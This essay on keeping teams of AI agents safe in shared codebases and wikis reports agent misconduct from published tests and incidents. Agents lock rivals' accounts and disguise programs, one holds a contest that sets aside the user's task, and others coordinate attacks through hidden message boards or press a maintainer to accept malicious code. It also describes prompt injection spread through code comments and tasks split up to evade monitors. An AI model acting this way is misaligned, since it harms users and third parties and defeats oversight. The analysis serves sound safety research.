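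Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant dishonestly poses as many. Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that this is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. One possible solution is a personhood credential, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential, which they can use on a website without revealing their name. This would make it much harder for one operator to cast 100 votes, though people could still lend or sell their credentials to agents. The credential also hides its holder's identity by design, so a project could not use it to find out whom to ask about a bad change.

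### A protocol for agents with different owners

When one company runs all the agents, its planner or staff can settle conflicts between them. That doesn't work if two companies' agents change the same code and neither company can give orders to the other's agent. *MPAC* (Multi-Principal Agent Coordination, 2026) proposes a protocol, a set of standard messages, for this situation. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for.

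Suppose two companies maintain the shop's program together. One company's agent tries to make `total()` return cents, and the other's tries to keep it returning euros.

1. Both agents join a shared session, and each states whom it acts for.
2. Before changing anything, each agent declares its intention, including its goal and the parts of the work it expects to touch.
3. The system notices that both intentions involve `total()`. It creates a conflict record, which lists the agents and the intentions that clash.
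4. The agents respond. If they can't agree, the conflict goes to someone whom both companies have authorised to decide, who may be a human.
5. The log keeps the decision. A change that relies on an outdated version doesn't go through.

The log would record what each agent meant to do, who objected and who decided. If the accounting program later broke, the companies would know whom to ask. Declared intentions could also keep agents from misreading the purpose of a partner's work and overwriting it, as some did in the tests by Mediratta and colleagues.

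MPAC comes with working software in two programming languages, and its demonstrations include agents working on code and planning a family trip. In one test, three agents reviewing code finished almost five times as fast as when a person coordinated them one after another. The agents saved time by waiting less, while each decision took about as long as it did under the human coordinator.

This shows, unsurprisingly, that the messages work and that a person who relays everything is slow. A more useful test would compare MPAC with what developers already do, such as working on branches and using a merge queue, and measure whether the combined code works better. A test with three cooperative agents also can't show what happens with hundreds, or with one that lies about its intentions.

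Honest agents can leave things out too. If the agent that wrote the sales report had declared only its new file, the system would have detected no overlap with the change to `total()`. The agent would also have needed to declare that its report relied on `total()` returning euros.

Logging an agent's changes also doesn't oblige its owner to repair any damage. Two companies that share a codebase can require repairs by contract. A public wiki usually has no such agreement with the owner of an agent that starts editing uninvited, so its volunteers can block the account but generally have to make the repairs themselves.

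## Which dangers do rules made for volunteers leave uncovered?

Wikipedia's rules suit editors who get tired, remember being blocked and make different mistakes from one another, but AI agents may do none of these things. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), a scoping review that maps existing research, examines which rules still work for AI agents. It screened 160 papers on platforms such as Wikipedia, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, on systems for measuring trust, and on teams of AI agents.

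The review proposes nine design considerations for agents that build a shared body of knowledge. One is to accept a contribution unless someone objects, instead of voting on everything. Another is to judge how contributors behave and not whether they are right, as Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee does. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, a companion paper, turns several of the nine into a detailed procedure:

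| Volunteers' practice | What changes with agents | Johnson's version |
|---|---|---|
| An edit stands unless someone objects | Agents can respond within seconds | A new entry goes in after a few hours without an objection |
| Newcomers earn trust gradually | A new identity costs almost nothing | New agents have the least influence and can't review |
| Editors may make only three reverts a day | One operator can run many agents | Each agent may dispute only a few entries in a given period |
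| Penalties discourage bad behaviour | An agent may not remember its last penalty | The system itself slows or blocks the agent |
| Many people's judgements average out | Copies of one model make the same mistakes | Any established agent may review, but nothing requires different models |
| Editors talk until they agree | Agents agree too easily | Reviewers can't see each other's votes until voting closes |

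The first three practices carry over to agents with adjustments. The last three depend on memory, variety and independence, which agents may lack. Johnson's remedy for the lack of variety is weak.

### Can good behaviour keep out false statements?

Hallucinations are false statements that language models make confidently and without any intention to deceive. The review calls their build-up in a shared work "hallucination debt". Its central claim is that rules of conduct cannot prevent this build-up, because false knowledge will accumulate however well the agents behave unless their work is checked against the outside world.

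Suppose an agent writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a book that does not exist. If it makes only one edit, explains it politely and formats the citation correctly, it breaks no rule about reverting or discussion. Only someone who looks for the book will discover the problem.

Wikipedia has never relied on conduct rules alone, so its success isn't evidence against this claim. Its volunteers also vet sources and argue over wording in public, as DiResta describes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. The claim is slightly too strong, because agents can find some errors by comparing entries, as CLAIRE does. But a contradiction doesn't show which entry is wrong, and comparison won't catch a false statement that contradicts no other entry.

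Johnson simulated the procedure with 100 simple programs instead of language models. They reviewed 1,000 entries, of which half were good, 30% mediocre and 20% bad. Honest programs made up 40% of the group in one scenario and 25% in a harder one. The others approved everything, copied the most respected voter, malfunctioned or cheated in various ways. The table shows what share of the accepted entries were not good:

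| Procedure | 40% honest | 25% honest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 49% | 57% |
| Simple majority vote | 21% | 26% |
| Johnson's procedure | 17% | 19% |
| The same, but with visible votes | 26% | 28% |

Nearly a fifth of the accepted entries were still mediocre or bad. This doesn't confirm the review's claim, because the honest programs were given each entry's true quality and voted accordingly. Real agents would need an outside check to learn that quality. The simulation therefore shows how voting rules cope with bad reviewers, but it doesn't cover honest reviewers who are wrong.

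The simulation also provides no useful evidence about sanctions. Johnson reports that they never came into effect, although the results list 3% to 7% of honest and malfunctioning programs as having received them.

The argument for the review's claim is strong, but it is based on what conduct rules can detect, and Johnson's simulation adds little to it.

### Five reviewers with the same blind spot

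Extra reviewers catch more false statements only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose five reviewers check every change, and each misses 20% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss an error is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so about three errors in 10,000 get through. If the reviewers are copies of one model that always miss the same errors, 2,000 get through with five approvals each, as many as a single reviewer would miss.

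Even if real copies share only some of their mistakes, a small overlap matters a great deal. Suppose the five act as a single reviewer in some cases and independently in the rest:

| Cases in which the five act as one | Errors that all five miss | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 3 |
| One in ten | 2.0% | 203 |
| Half | 10.0% | 1,002 |
| All | 20.0% | 2,000 |

With an overlap of one case in ten, adding 95 reviewers would reduce the missed errors only from 203 to 200, because almost all of the remaining errors are ones that every reviewer misses.

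There is good evidence that copies behave alike. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject, several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all chose to keep sending requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Volunteer projects rarely have to deal with everyone making the same bad decision at once.

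These experiments used identical or very similar agents, and Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. The experiments also measured what agents chose to do, not which errors they missed. It is therefore still uncertain how often reviewers would miss the same errors.

Reputation scores could make shared errors worse. In Johnson's simulation, a reviewer gains reputation by voting with the weighted majority, apart from some random noise. If five copies of one model approved the same false entry, they would usually all gain influence. They would lose that influence only if a reviewer without the same blind spot later disputed the entry successfully.

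### Going along with the group

Agents can also fail as a group when they don't share what only one of them knows. Suppose four agents must choose a payment library for the shop's program. All four know the same three advantages of library A, and each knows one advantage of library B that the others don't. If they pool what they know, B has four advantages to A's three, but if they discuss only what they all know, A looks like the obvious choice.

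Anthropic ran tests of this kind with groups of four agents, which discussed two options and then voted. The scenarios included hiring and buying property, and each model took part in 400 rounds. With most models, the group chose the better option in only 17% to 36% of rounds. Groups of Mythos 5, another Claude model, chose it in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in sharing and using the information.

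Anthropic notes that people make the same mistake, but it still weakens the rule that a contribution stands unless someone objects. Johnson favours that rule partly because agents who would approve anything do not affect the outcome. But the rule also needs any agent that knows of a problem to speak up, and most models in this test did poorly when only one member had the decisive facts.

Hiding votes until everyone has voted prevents reviewers from copying each other. It had the largest effect of any single measure in Johnson's simulation. But a tenth of the programs in that simulation only copied the most respected voter, so the benefit for real agents could be quite different. Hiding votes also doesn't help when reviewers share the same errors from the start.

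Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI believes its agents defer to other agents partly because it trained them to work under an agent that assigns tasks. That habit is useful in a team with a good planner but bad for a reviewer, whose job is to disagree when something is wrong.

### False notes that become sources

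Wikipedia editors call it "citogenesis" when a newspaper copies an error from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the newspaper as proof. Johnson warns that the same thing can happen among agents, much faster and inside the shared work. One agent invents a claim that passes review, and other agents then cite it as an established fact.

Errors can spread quickly when agents reuse each other's notes. Suppose 1% of the first notes in a shared database are false. In each later round, each new note draws on two different notes from the round before. A new note is false if either source was, and agents also introduce new errors 1% of the time. The share of false notes rises to 3% after one round, 7% after two, 14% after three and 27% after four. If an outside check removes nine out of ten false notes before anyone uses them, the share stays near 0.1%.

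This model is pessimistic, because an error in a source doesn't always affect the conclusion, and later agents may notice it. How often they notice depends on which AI model they run on. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports, but nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

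The newer models are clearly better at this, but the test gave them overlapping reports to compare, and a note in a codebase often has no second report to check it against. Agents can't just become more suspicious of everyone either, because they would then also dismiss the one colleague who has the decisive fact. Human institutions trust people selectively, based on their record and their interests, but agents usually have no such record for each other.

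### Instructions hidden in the work

A shared artifact can also carry instructions that its owners never approved. A person who reads "ignore your task and delete this section" in a Wikipedia article will recognise it as vandalism. A language model receives its orders and its reading material in the same form, as text, and may confuse them. Programmers call an attack that exploits this "prompt injection". In a shared codebase it could spread like this:

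1. Someone hides an instruction in a comment in one file.
2. An agent opens the file for its own task and follows the comment.
3. If the comment also asks its readers to repeat it, the agent copies it into other files that it changes.
4. Other agents read those files, and the process continues without the original author.

Anderson traces research on self-copying instructions of this kind to work by Lee and Tiwari in 2024. More reassuringly, experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2026 found that the risk of undesirable ideas spreading between agents was easy to reduce at present. Anderson suspects that this may be partly because the ideas that would spread in a real team are hard to imitate in an experiment. Weckbecker and colleagues studied influence through associations that don't look like instructions and would be much harder for a filter to find.

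Agents can't protect themselves by ignoring all comments, because some comments record how a dispute ended. A project could instead keep binding decisions in a file that only a planner or a named person can change, and tell agents to treat every other comment as information rather than instructions. This would limit the damage if agents reliably kept to that distinction, which they find difficult.

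### Fights that outrun the referee

Wikipedia's rules on edit warring assume that opponents fight only by editing. Anthropic set up a conflict in which opponents could do more than edit. It gave three copies of one model four hours to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. Each copy started with no information about the others.

The agents quickly assumed that the others were sabotaging them. They locked each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own programs as someone else's. In some runs, the conflict was never settled, so this was a lasting edit war over a running program, in which the agents did much more than revert each other's changes.

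The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran 120 conflicts with each model. Most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end, while 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some runs, though, the more capable models locked the others out before making peace.

A truce also isn't always what the users wanted, and agents may settle a dispute that the people who gave the conflicting orders should have settled. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. One agent privately looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

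A limit on reverts would not have stopped an agent from locking an opponent's account. Wikipedia prevents this by not letting ordinary editors block anyone. The agents in this experiment had administrator rights on the shared machine. Removing those rights would apply Wikipedia's approach directly to agents, although the experiment did not test this.

Speed is harder to deal with. Most of the conflicts between the newer models ended within two hours, so an administrator who checked once a day would have found the losing side already locked out. Requiring a person to approve each step slows the agents down, but the person's attention fades. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of requests from its coding tool, and looked less carefully the more requests they saw. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests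 may have been harmless.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to supervise agents: reconstructing afterwards what an agent did, watching it while it works, and setting its task and permissions before it starts. The study finds that all three are necessary but limited. Only permissions set beforehand are sure to be in place before an agent does something that can't be undone.

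### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Testing each agent separately does not show that a team is safe. Suppose the shop forbids its agents to reveal who bought what. One agent publishes a list of order numbers with customers' names, for deliveries. Another publishes the same order numbers with the products bought, for a sales analysis. A program that checks each list for names next to products will pass both, but anyone who has the two lists can use the order numbers to work out who bought what.

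Computer scientists say that a property "composes" if a group has it whenever all its members do. Anderson argues that safety often does not compose, and discusses three incidents.

In the first, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for a spying campaign. The group's system split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the individual tasks. This is the clearest case of the problem in the example, although a person arranged it deliberately.

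The second arose without such a person. During tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left each other messages in a place nobody had intended for messages, shared methods of attack, and sometimes justified continuing by pointing out that other agents were doing the same. OpenAI cleared the first message board without realizing what it was, and the agents later set up another.

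Here it is less certain that the group made its members worse. Anderson points out that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse such tasks. But sharing methods may have let agents succeed where they would have failed alone, and there is no evidence that any of them tried to stop or report the attack.

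In the third incident, the model Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary use.

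All three cases involved hacking rather than a team writing an encyclopedia or a program. They still show that a monitor has to examine the actions of different agents together. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed to detect a harmful task that someone had divided among the agents. AI developers also seldom publish tests of groups of agents. Anderson found only two kinds in their safety reports, one of which was a simulated business competition.

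### How Anthropic contained 1,000 agents

The team that wrote the second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had several layers of protection, which Martin describes:

- **Isolation.** Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer without internet access. A gateway outside the sandboxes passed on only three kinds of traffic: requests to the model, to the shared code and to the shared database.
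- **Checks beforehand.** A program judged every command and every change to a file before it took effect.
- **Review afterwards.** A separate monitor went through all the team's actions.
- **A test of the result.** A grader checked each proof that the agents submitted to the main branch.

The layers cover different dangers. Isolation would have prevented attacks on other companies like those in the hacking tests, as long as the sandboxes held. The grader kept false proofs out of the finished work, however many agents believed them. Agents could still mislead each other or pass on bad instructions through the database, since it was built for sharing notes. A check on single commands can miss a harmful plan spread over many agents. The later review therefore matters most for that danger, if it connects what different agents did.

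The team finished its proof, so the controls did not prevent useful large-scale work. Martin cautiously concludes that such teams can reach ambitious goals within carefully designed boundaries. But proving a theorem gives agents little reason to break out or deceive anyone, so this success can't show how the controls would perform against a team trying to get around them.

### Mixed models, outside checks and full logs

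One response to shared errors is to mix models. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, preferably from a different family, but cites no test of this. Johnson calls the variety of reviewers an open problem. Models from different companies may still share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. Mixing models among the workers might also make coordination harder, though the higher rate of merge conflicts between different products on GitHub is weak evidence for that. It seems more sensible to mix models among the reviewers first, since they don't need to write code together.

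The evidence for outside checks is much stronger. A proof checker does not share the agents' blind spots, and ordinary tests caught many broken combinations in the coding experiments. But these tools can only check what a program can judge. An encyclopedia relies on published sources as its outside check, and someone must decide which sources to trust. DiResta notes that Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who became a critic, has argued for treating the newspaper The Epoch Times as reliable. Whoever wins such an argument influences many articles at once, so the process for deciding which sources to trust also needs protection.

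Agents also have an advantage over volunteers in that a company can record everything they do, including much of their reasoning, whereas Wikipedia has records only of what its editors save or post. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August while preparing records for an outside evaluator.

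Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading the 9.2 million at one a minute would take a person more than 17 years without a break. Full logs are an advantage, but a company has to know where to look and needs AI to read them. If the AI reading the logs is closely related to the agents that produced them, it may miss the same problems they did.

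The other advantage is that a company can stop an agent at once and start a fresh one, without offending or losing a volunteer. That should help when the agent has picked up a false belief or a hidden instruction during its work. It helps much less when the fault lies in the model, because the new copy will probably do the same thing in the same situation. And if a poisoned comment in the shared work misled the first agent, it can mislead the replacement too, so the project has to find and remove the comment first. None of the experiments has measured how often a fresh copy repeats its predecessor's mistake.
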